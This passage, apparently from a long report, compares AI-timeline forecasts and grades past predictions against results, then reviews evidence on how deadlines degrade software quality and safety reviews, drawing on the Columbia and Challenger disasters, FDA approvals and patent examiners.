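| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Late 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
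| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | General AI | 50% by July 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 40% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 40% by 2050 |

### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. A SAR could exist inside one company for months before anyone else knew, whereas LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, reasonably cheap and good enough to convince most of the panel. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Adding the medians, a rough method, puts the second event in about 2044.

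But definitions can't explain the whole difference. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI both cover nearly all mental work, and TED-AI must match top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, as LEAP's AGI must. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The project's forecast assumes that nobody slows down, but that assumption alone could explain the gap only if LEAP's experts considered a very long slowdown likely.

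LEAP's panellists also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, the evidence that led Christiano to revise his forecast. A survey today would probably produce earlier dates. But in August, before METR's report, Kokotajlo already thought there was an even chance of a SAR arriving before 2029, so the new evidence can explain only part of the disagreement.

Inside information is harder to assess. In April the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than it did and were still repeating their predictions. The group gave this a little weight because it would be strange for AI to automate coding by 2029 if nobody at the companies saw it coming. METR has now supported part of what those researchers were saying. However, Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation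 it needs. Mowshowitz thinks inside access should have mattered less than it did, because the companies had been publicly describing their acceleration for months.

Selection probably matters too, because people who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to spend their careers forecasting it. A forecasting survey run by the AI Digest at the end of 2024 shows how strong this effect can be. Its 421 respondents were recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The AI safety field is also small, and many of its members know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. LEAP may also have a selection effect, since its members are people willing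 to answer monthly surveys, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of decades.

Forecasters disagree most deeply about self-improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the case for imminent superintelligence into the claims that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly everything, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim predicts both what will happen and how soon, so someone can accept that all of it will happen and still expect it to take decades. Tadepalli similarly accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that general superintelligence will soon follow.

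Forecasters can agree about the next few years of test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. When Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031, he and Erdil differed mainly on how much high scores would matter. Alexander calls the effect of AI self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He can imagine it stalling for lack of computing power or accelerating almost without limit, and he doubts that anyone knows which will happen.

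### Forecasts that have come due

The AI Digest's survey is one of the better tests of forecasters' accuracy because respondents gave specific numbers for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
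| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

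The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but worse on real-world events. For example, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They also underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point. Its figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasts would still have been too low with the correct figure, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion.

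LEAP's panellists underestimated progress even on benchmarks. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed. The set was small, so a few extra solutions could raise the score a lot. However, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

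The time-horizon forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave went out of date even sooner. Experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public three. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two. Part of this miss also came from outdated information. LEAP had told panellists that the record was 1.5 hours, because METR had not yet published a result for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

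In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

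Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had scored 94% by September 2026.

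Todd says he made errors because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further. He had corrected his approach by the end of 2025.

His comparison is good evidence that forecasters should have expected faster progress, but it covers a single period. One general acceleration would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten forecasts that were too slow are not ten independent mistakes. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

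The company leaders' record also depends on which forecasts one counts. TechBullion notes that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, which puts his deadline between February and August 2027. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a similar deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers that prediction unlikely to come true, but gives the company some credit for making one at all.

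### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by comparing the speed of real events with that of the story. In April 2026 it put the ratio at about 65%, meaning that a year of events in the story was taking about 18 months. By August its estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. This is a good result for a scenario that its authors expected to be faster than reality. Revenue was higher than in the story, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

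The 65% figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and results varied widely between predictions. The scenario's central idea was that AI would speed up AI research, and the group estimated that this effect had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which had not happened. The group considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error.

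METR's report reversed the most important of these results. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, the speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly during 2026 or their earlier estimates of it were too low. Those estimates relied largely on staff surveys and other indirect evidence, so some of the change probably came from better measurement.

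Less than three months before the update, even the fastest version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate is uncertain. If Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be well below 1.7-fold and the model's error would be much smaller. But if METR's central estimate is right, the people who expected some of the fastest progress still underestimated it, and were too confident about how fast it could go.

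Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI will master measurable tasks, so it makes sense to move AGI forecasts that depend on that progress earlier. This correction helps less with LEAP's date of 2050, which also depends on how much else AI must learn and on when the panel will agree that it has done so. Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest's survey who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the scores don't favor either group's timeline.

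## What does time pressure do to development teams?

Teams under time pressure usually work faster and produce lower-quality work. Researchers have studied deadlines in ordinary software development since the 1980s, which makes it a useful comparison for AI developers who believe the latest forecasts.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Time pressure was the main subject of only 29 of them. The review compared effects using studies that measured what teams or experimental subjects produced, leaving out opinion surveys. Seven results showed more efficient work under pressure, two showed a gain that reversed once the pressure became too great, and two showed less efficient work. Nine results showed lower quality and three showed higher quality.

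This count includes results that could easily have arisen by chance. Without those, seven results show lower quality and one shows higher quality, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is not. In a study of more than 200 software projects, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest. But the researcher measured pressure by how unevenly teams completed tasks from month to month, and poor planning could cause both uneven work and defects. Journals may also have published fewer of the studies that found no effect.

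The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. In an experiment with 130 students who tested software by hand, those with a time limit found fewer defects in total but more per hour. Several hurried testers working separately could have found 71% more defects for the same total effort. In another experiment, students writing database queries got no faster under pressure and wrote fewer correct ones. Complicated logic may be especially hard to rush. At one telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 70% of the defects in algorithms, but only 17% of the defects involving a missing or incorrect feature.

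### A company that decided too quickly

*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) studied how an internet start-up made decisions over 19 months. According to Kuutila and colleagues' summary, the company grew from a group of four students into a $125 million business and then went bankrupt.

The managers believed that an internet company had to decide quickly, and at first quick decisions helped the company grow. Faster growth then seemed to require even faster decisions. The managers added to the urgency with a "state of emergency" address meant to "light a fire under the company". Decisions sped up, which led to more growth and more demand for speed. Success strengthened the sense of urgency, although earlier theory had predicted that it would fade after the first success.

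Eventually deciding fast became more important than deciding correctly, so the board ignored valid objections and made bad decisions. An objection takes time to consider whether or not it is right, so in a company that values speed above all, anyone who raises one becomes an obstacle. This can silence people even if nobody punishes them.

The study covers one company, and many internet start-ups of that period failed, so it can't show that slower decisions would have saved this one. It is better evidence of how a habit that helped a company at first can later stop its managers from listening.

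Time pressure does not always silence people. Kuutila and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more responsible for doing so. A deadline may make a problem feel urgent to the person who finds it, but the company's culture determines what happens to the warning.

### Less information and less testing

People in a hurry also examine less information before they decide. In an eye-tracking experiment, students choosing software to acquire spent less time on each item under time pressure and concentrated on general topics instead of details. They also felt less confident and were more inclined to postpone the decision. They searched for information best when they had a time limit and had to explain their choice in writing, which suggests that requiring written explanations could be an easy partial remedy.

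*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) reports that early in simulated projects, people who felt urgency tended to make assumptions without verifying them and to focus too much on the technical solution.

Advice from an AI can make this worse. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. When people saw an AI's recommendation before trying the puzzle themselves, those under time pressure overrelied on it more often. The researchers think people start from the recommendation and, when hurried, don't adjust far enough away from it.

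People may also hurry more than they need to. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. People took about 30 seconds per review with no time limit, but only about 20 with a 30-second limit. If the AI also gave a written explanation, they became significantly worse at telling good advice from bad. The stakes were small, but staff at AI companies face a similar task when they review an AI's code or test results against a deadline.

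Testing suffers under time pressure because it usually comes last. Suppose a team plans 16 weeks of development and four weeks of testing before a fixed release date. If development takes three weeks longer than planned, only one week remains for testing. A 19% overrun in development has cut testing by 75%, though nobody decided that testing mattered less. The rushed development may also have introduced more defects for the testers to find.

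Kuutila and colleagues cite a study of eight projects. In six of them, overly aggressive delivery dates led teams to omit quality checks, and those six projects failed. In a separate survey of 226 people at software companies, respondents named time pressure more often than any other obstacle to reviewing software.

### Shortcuts that create more work

A shortcut can save time now but lose more time later. At a telecom company, pressure on project budgets prevented a proper company-wide solution to a technical problem. Instead, at least 12 teams each protected their own budget by making the same cheap patch, so the company paid for it many times.

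*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how such savings can become self-reinforcing. It draws mainly on interviews with 56 people to study two improvement programmes at a division of an American carmaker. One programme cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one day. The other, which was meant to speed up product development, achieved few of its aims.

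The development programme required engineers to learn new tools and to document their designs so that later projects could reuse them. The engineers still had all their old work and a launch date to meet. An engineer who skipped the documentation finished sooner, but later teams had fewer designs to reuse, which left them with more work and less time to document it.

A team that is behind schedule spends less time on upkeep, such as maintaining its tools and removing the causes of defects. Output rises immediately, but later defects become more common and repairs take more time, so the team falls behind again and cuts upkeep further. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle a capability trap.

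A hypothetical team has 4,000 working hours a quarter and normally spends 2,800 on new work, 400 on repairs and 800 on upkeep. Its managers then ask for 2,900 hours of new work. In this example, every hour of skipped upkeep adds one hour of repairs to each later quarter.

| Quarter | New work | Repairs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2,800 | 400 | 800 |
| 1 | 2,900 | 400 | 700 |
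| 2 | 2,900 | 500 | 600 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 700 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,900 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 0 |

The team meets the higher target for a year, gaining 400 hours of new work. In the fifth quarter it does 700 hours less new work than before the change. Returning to 800 hours of upkeep then would only stop repairs from growing, and would leave 1,300 hours for new work. If skipped upkeep created fewer repairs, new work would fall later, but it would still fall as long as the managers kept the higher target.

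Managers find the trap hard to see because pressure seems to work at first. They push people to work harder, output rises, and they conclude that the staff had been lazy. Workers strengthen this belief when they hide their shortcuts. One project manager at the carmaker had to phone his boss with a progress report every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which would have convinced the boss that the calls had worked. But the team was already working around the clock, and the calls took up some of its time.

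The account relies mostly on people's memories of two programmes at one company, and there was little data on how the development programme performed. But the same executive led both programmes, so a difference in senior leadership is unlikely to explain why only one succeeded. A likelier reason is that improvements often produce results within a year in factories but can take several years in product development.

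Oliva and Sterman's *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (2001) describes a related problem in service companies. It proposes that these companies tend to reduce the level of service they provide because services are intangible and depend heavily on labour. This can lock whole industries into a cycle of falling standards, in which a company may stop noticing a shortfall because it now expects less. Oliva and Sterman based their model on interviews, observations, company records and statistical estimates.

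### Why developers hide delays

Some developers take shortcuts because they are afraid to admit they are late. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) gives the example of a team installing software in a new factory. The team was running late and chose a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system. It met the deadline, but a few months later the software failed and shut down the factory, which cost more than a delay would have.

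Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled how developers respond to impossible deadlines in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In his model, two developers work for the same manager. Each has a probability p of getting an impossible deadline, and neither knows whether the other has one. A developer who gets one can report the delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't detect.

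A developer who reports a delay suffers a career penalty, C, but only if the other developer appears to be on time. If one developer takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty, Q₁, because poor software damages the company's reputation. If both take shortcuts, each suffers a penalty, Q₂, which is between Q₁ and C.

Suppose the other developer always reports delays honestly. Reporting a delay then looks bad only if the other developer's deadline was achievable, which has a probability of 1 − p. Honesty is the better choice when:

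(1 − p) × C ≤ Q₁

The critical probability is therefore:

p = 1 − Q₁ / C

If C is 4 and Q₁ is 2, the critical probability is 0.5. When impossible deadlines are less likely than that, developers take a shortcut whenever they get one. When they are more likely, both developers can do better by being honest, because missed deadlines are so common that they carry little stigma. Austin concludes that managers can eliminate shortcuts by making impossible deadlines more common. Adding slack to the schedule may fail to protect quality, because missing one of the few remaining impossible deadlines is more embarrassing.

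The conclusion depends on the two developers trusting each other. If one always takes shortcuts, the other never gains by being honest, because the honest developer always looks worse. It is therefore stable for both to take shortcuts, no matter how common impossible deadlines are. Austin assumes that above the critical probability, developers will settle on honesty because it is better for both.

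*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test of the model, using C = 4 and Q₁ = 2. In one experiment, 48 students only chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. In the other, 124 students also did simple web-programming tasks. The penalties reduced the students' pay.

| Chance of an impossible deadline | Austin's prediction | Honest choices, first experiment | Honest choices, programming experiment |
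|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Shortcuts | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | Honesty | Not tested | 55% |
| 60% | Honesty | 58% | Not tested |
| 70% | Honesty | Not tested | 63% |
| 75% | Honesty | 56% | Not tested |
| 90% | Honesty | 79% | 60% |

Students with impossible deadlines were more honest when such deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, but their honesty did not increase suddenly at 50%. Basten and colleagues conclude that the real threshold is higher than the theoretical one.

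Even so, the experiments give managers little reason to set more impossible deadlines. In the programming experiment, raising the chance of an impossible deadline from 40% to 90% increased shortcuts from 26% of all assignments to 36%. Shortcuts rose because many more students were under pressure, even though a larger share of those students were honest.

Reducing the career penalty looks more promising. In the example, halving C from 4 to 2 lowers the critical probability to zero, so two developers who trust each other can be honest no matter how rare impossible deadlines are. Basten and colleagues suggest rewarding quality more than meeting deadlines. According to INFORMS, Austin also advised managers to keep a realistic estimate for planning, separate from the tighter deadline they give developers.

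Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, finds the analysis interesting but impractical because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties or probabilities. He points out that regular code reviews would make a lone shortcut easier to detect. This would weaken Austin's assumption that managers can't see shortcuts.

### When pressure does less harm

Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to medium amounts of time pressure improve efficiency, at least in the short term. Pressure can focus a team on what the product really needs, and in one experiment it made people less willing to continue a failing project. The type of pressure may matter too. In a survey of software teams, people who found time pressure stimulating reported better decisions, while those who found it annoying or upsetting reported no clear effect.

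Good management can reduce the harm from time pressure. Another survey found that team processes improved with pressure up to a point and then got worse, but that this decline did not occur in teams whose leaders paced and coordinated the work well. At a large software company, managers added periods with no assigned tasks after several weeks of normal development. Teams used this time to review their work and deal with surprises, and they kept to their schedules better than before.

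Experience and support from colleagues can also help. The 2017 review by Kuutila and colleagues cites evidence that experienced auditors make fewer errors under time pressure, and that team support offset some of the pressure's effects on engineers' job satisfaction and progress towards their goals. But the evidence on experience is mixed. In a software-maintenance experiment, time pressure improved performance by 16% among less knowledgeable people and by only 6% among more knowledgeable people.

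Flexible deadlines may prevent some of the damage. When Mozilla began releasing new versions of its Firefox browser more often, the total number of bugs did not increase, although the number of the most serious ones did. The reviewers suspect that the pressure was lower because developers could move an unfinished feature to the next release.

### What does not carry over to AI development

Most of these studies counted ordinary software defects, which users often notice and report. A dangerous ability that testers miss in an AI model may produce no complaints until someone misuses it. An AI company that cut too much testing could therefore get less warning than a software company would. The harm from one missed problem could also be much greater. In that respect, accidents in other industries and regulators' deadlines are a closer comparison.

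The studies are also about people, whereas AI now does much of the work at AI companies. AI agents don't get tired, and a company with enough computing power can run many tests at once, so it may be able to shorten testing with less loss of quality than the studies suggest. But people still have to interpret the results and decide whether to release the model, so the time pressure may move to them.

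Kuutila and colleagues recommend short development cycles with testing in each one, to avoid a single rush at the end. This is harder to apply to AI models. A company can test a model during training, but some problems may appear only late in the process.

Fast decisions may also be more justified in AI than in most industries. Judge and Miller (1991) found that companies that decided quickly performed better only in fast-changing environments, and AI development is one. They also found that fast decision-makers considered many alternatives at the same time. Speed therefore doesn't have to mean ignoring objections, although it did at Perlow's start-up.

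The capability trap depends on a company still being around when the extra repairs are needed. A developer who expects AI to take over its research next year may reasonably skip upkeep that would take three years to show benefits. If that forecast is wrong, the developer will have to do later safety work with worse tools and a backlog of repairs.

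## What happens when a safety review has a fixed date?

Reviewers with less time tend to approve more, and some of what they approve is worse. The best evidence comes from US patent examiners, because economists could compare the same examiners with more and less time. NASA's loss of two space shuttles did much more harm, but it is harder to tell how much deadlines contributed.

### Columbia and the February 2004 date

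The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken through the heat protection on the left wing. In a summary published by Spaceflight Now, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gave the organisational causes as much weight as the physical one.

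One of those causes was the launch date of 19 February 2004, which NASA set in 2001 for a section of the International Space Station called Node 2. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it if the launch was late. The date was realistic when managers first approved it, but it stayed the same after delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

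Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In monthly briefings to NASA's head, typically more than half of the slides were about the remaining days of slack. Managers gained days by scheduling work over holidays, cutting back tests and doing more tasks in parallel. By December 2002 they thought the launch would probably be one to two months late, yet they kept the target, so they were accepting extra risk to meet a date they expected to miss. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the board believed the workforce, who described a good deal of it.

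NASA changed how it handled foam loss during this period. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris, but foam came off on most flights. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two foam wedges near the front of the tank. Until then, NASA had classified every bipod ramp loss it noticed as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

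On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 12 inches long came off a shuttle's bipod ramp during launch and hit one of the booster rockets. Specialists who had studied the photographs recommended the usual classification, "in-flight anomaly". Managers instead assigned an "action", which did not have to be completed before the next flight. They set its due date more than three weeks after the next planned launch, then moved it past Columbia's flight. A long delay to the next launch would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond a 180-day limit and made NASA miss its date for launching Node 2, a station module.

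NASA's safety office supported the decision to keep flying and estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The office seems to have counted one foam loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which gives 1/122, or about 0.8%. It left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. It also treated flights without usable pictures as if no foam had come off. The board used only flights with good pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses in 72, or about 10%. At that rate, NASA had nearly a one-in-five chance of another foam loss during the two flights it allowed before the action was due.

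Columbia was the second of those flights. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked about the foam strike mainly because it might affect the next launch. In an email she called the earlier rationale for flying "lousy", though she had not challenged it at the review where managers accepted it. NASA staff asked three separate times for pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the board's account at Spaceflight Now, but managers declined to get any.

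The board concluded that the 2004 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. Its caution was reasonable, because NASA had been getting used to foam for a decade before it chose the date. In 1992, one office declared foam damage an accepted risk, and NASA launched a shuttle before it had resolved the foam problem from the previous flight. Managers might have kept flying even without a deadline. The best evidence that the schedule mattered is the timing of the new classification. Managers departed from their own practice just when following it could have made them miss the date.

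### Challenger and the burden of proof

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing properly. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

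NASA had already called off one attempt to launch Challenger because of wind. That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony that one NASA official said he was "appalled" by this advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat". Thiokol then recommended launching, and Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into the flight.

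Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, Thiokol's staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had too little data to quantify the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved the seals would fail, because most of them did not fail.

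When evidence is weak, the burden of proof can determine the decision. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 20%, and NASA will accept up to 1%. NASA delays the launch if they have to show that the risk is below 1%, but goes ahead if they have to show that it is above 1%. A fixed date encourages NASA to require proof that the risk is too high, because launching is already the plan and anyone who wants a delay has to justify changing it.

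Mulloy defended himself by saying that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Organisations have reason to resist rules improvised at the last minute. But none of those flights had exposed the O-rings to such a low temperature, so the successes were weak evidence that this launch would be safe.

The testimony about schedule pressure was mixed. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said the remark about April made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position, at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol might have wanted to please NASA even without a launch date, but the date left it very little time to resist.

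The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the disaster's tenth anniversary, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that managers did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule that night. For years, engineers had found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, studied it, judged it tolerable and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". By 1986, managers could make a disastrous decision while following their usual procedures.

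Good evidence supports Vaughan's view. NASA had formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied Vaughan's term to the history of the foam, which was very similar. If she is right, postponing Challenger until a warmer day might have saved that crew but would not have corrected the belief that damaged seals were acceptable.

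However, schedules can also cause the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described. Feynman argued that engineers often could not meet the launch schedule under the original safety criteria, so people subtly changed the criteria to certify flights in time. Vaughan also saw production pressure as part of NASA's culture. The two explanations are compatible, because a single deadline may have had a modest effect on the final decision while years of deadlines helped change what everyone considered safe.

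### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approvals are more useful than two accidents for judging how often deadlines lead to bad decisions, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved many drugs under similar deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the reviews, and the FDA has agreed to target dates in return. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

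In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether these target dates affected safety. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the target date with those approved at other times. The new system had caused approvals to bunch up just before the target date, and the drugs approved then had more problems later than the others.

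| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| The drug received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in the two groups. For example, if 2% of the other drugs had left the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before the deadline had too.

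The bunching is good evidence that target dates affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, but it is less clear that they made those decisions worse. Reviewers may approve an easy application early and still be arguing about a doubtful one as the date approaches. Drugs approved just before the deadline could then be riskier even if the deadline did no harm. Drugs approved soon after the deadline would make a better comparison than those approved early, because they were probably also difficult cases but their reviewers took more time.

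The FDA disputed the study's data, and the researchers defended their conclusion in a published reply. The dispute is hard to dismiss because the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for withdrawals runs from a slight increase in the odds to a 28-fold increase. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so moving a handful of them from one group to the other could change the result substantially.

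### Patent examiners with less time

A patent examiner's work resembles a safety review, though the stakes are lower. The examiner looks for reasons to refuse an application, such as that the invention already exists or is obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't find and explain a good reason to refuse it has to grant the patent. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof. US examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on each application.

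*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) separates the effect of time from differences between examiners by comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. The US Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, so most promotions cut the hours allowed for an application by roughly 10% to 15%. The study covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technical field, so examiners were unlikely to be getting better applications after promotion.

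The table gives the hours allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields. The last column separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years in the job.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Rise after separating out experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
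| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

When an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. This is a large effect, given the overall grant rate of 68%.

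Other results also suggest that time is the cause. Refusals for obviousness, which take the most work, fell more than other kinds. Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then drifted down while they stayed at the same grade. If age or higher pay made examiners more lenient, the rates should have kept rising within a grade, because examiners were still getting older and receiving raises.

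Some of the additional patents were probably bad. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more resources on each application. Patents that examiners granted at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those they granted at grade 7. This suggests the extra grants were worse than average, though it doesn't prove that any particular patent was invalid.

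Looser supervision is the most serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off more decisions without a superior's approval, so carelessness rather than lack of time could explain the higher grant rates. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which didn't formally loosen supervision. Supervisors may have relaxed their checks informally, but they would then have had to tighten them again as each examiner spent longer at a grade. That seems less likely than examiners gradually learning to cope with fewer hours.

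### How well each case isolates the effect of time

| Case | Comparison | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | The same examiner with more and fewer hours | Looser supervision |
| Drugs | Approvals just before the target date and at other times | Difficult cases take longer |
| Columbia | Foam losses before and after the schedule tightened | NASA had grown used to foam |
| Challenger | None, only testimony about one decision | NASA had grown used to O-ring damage, and Thiokol wanted to please a customer |

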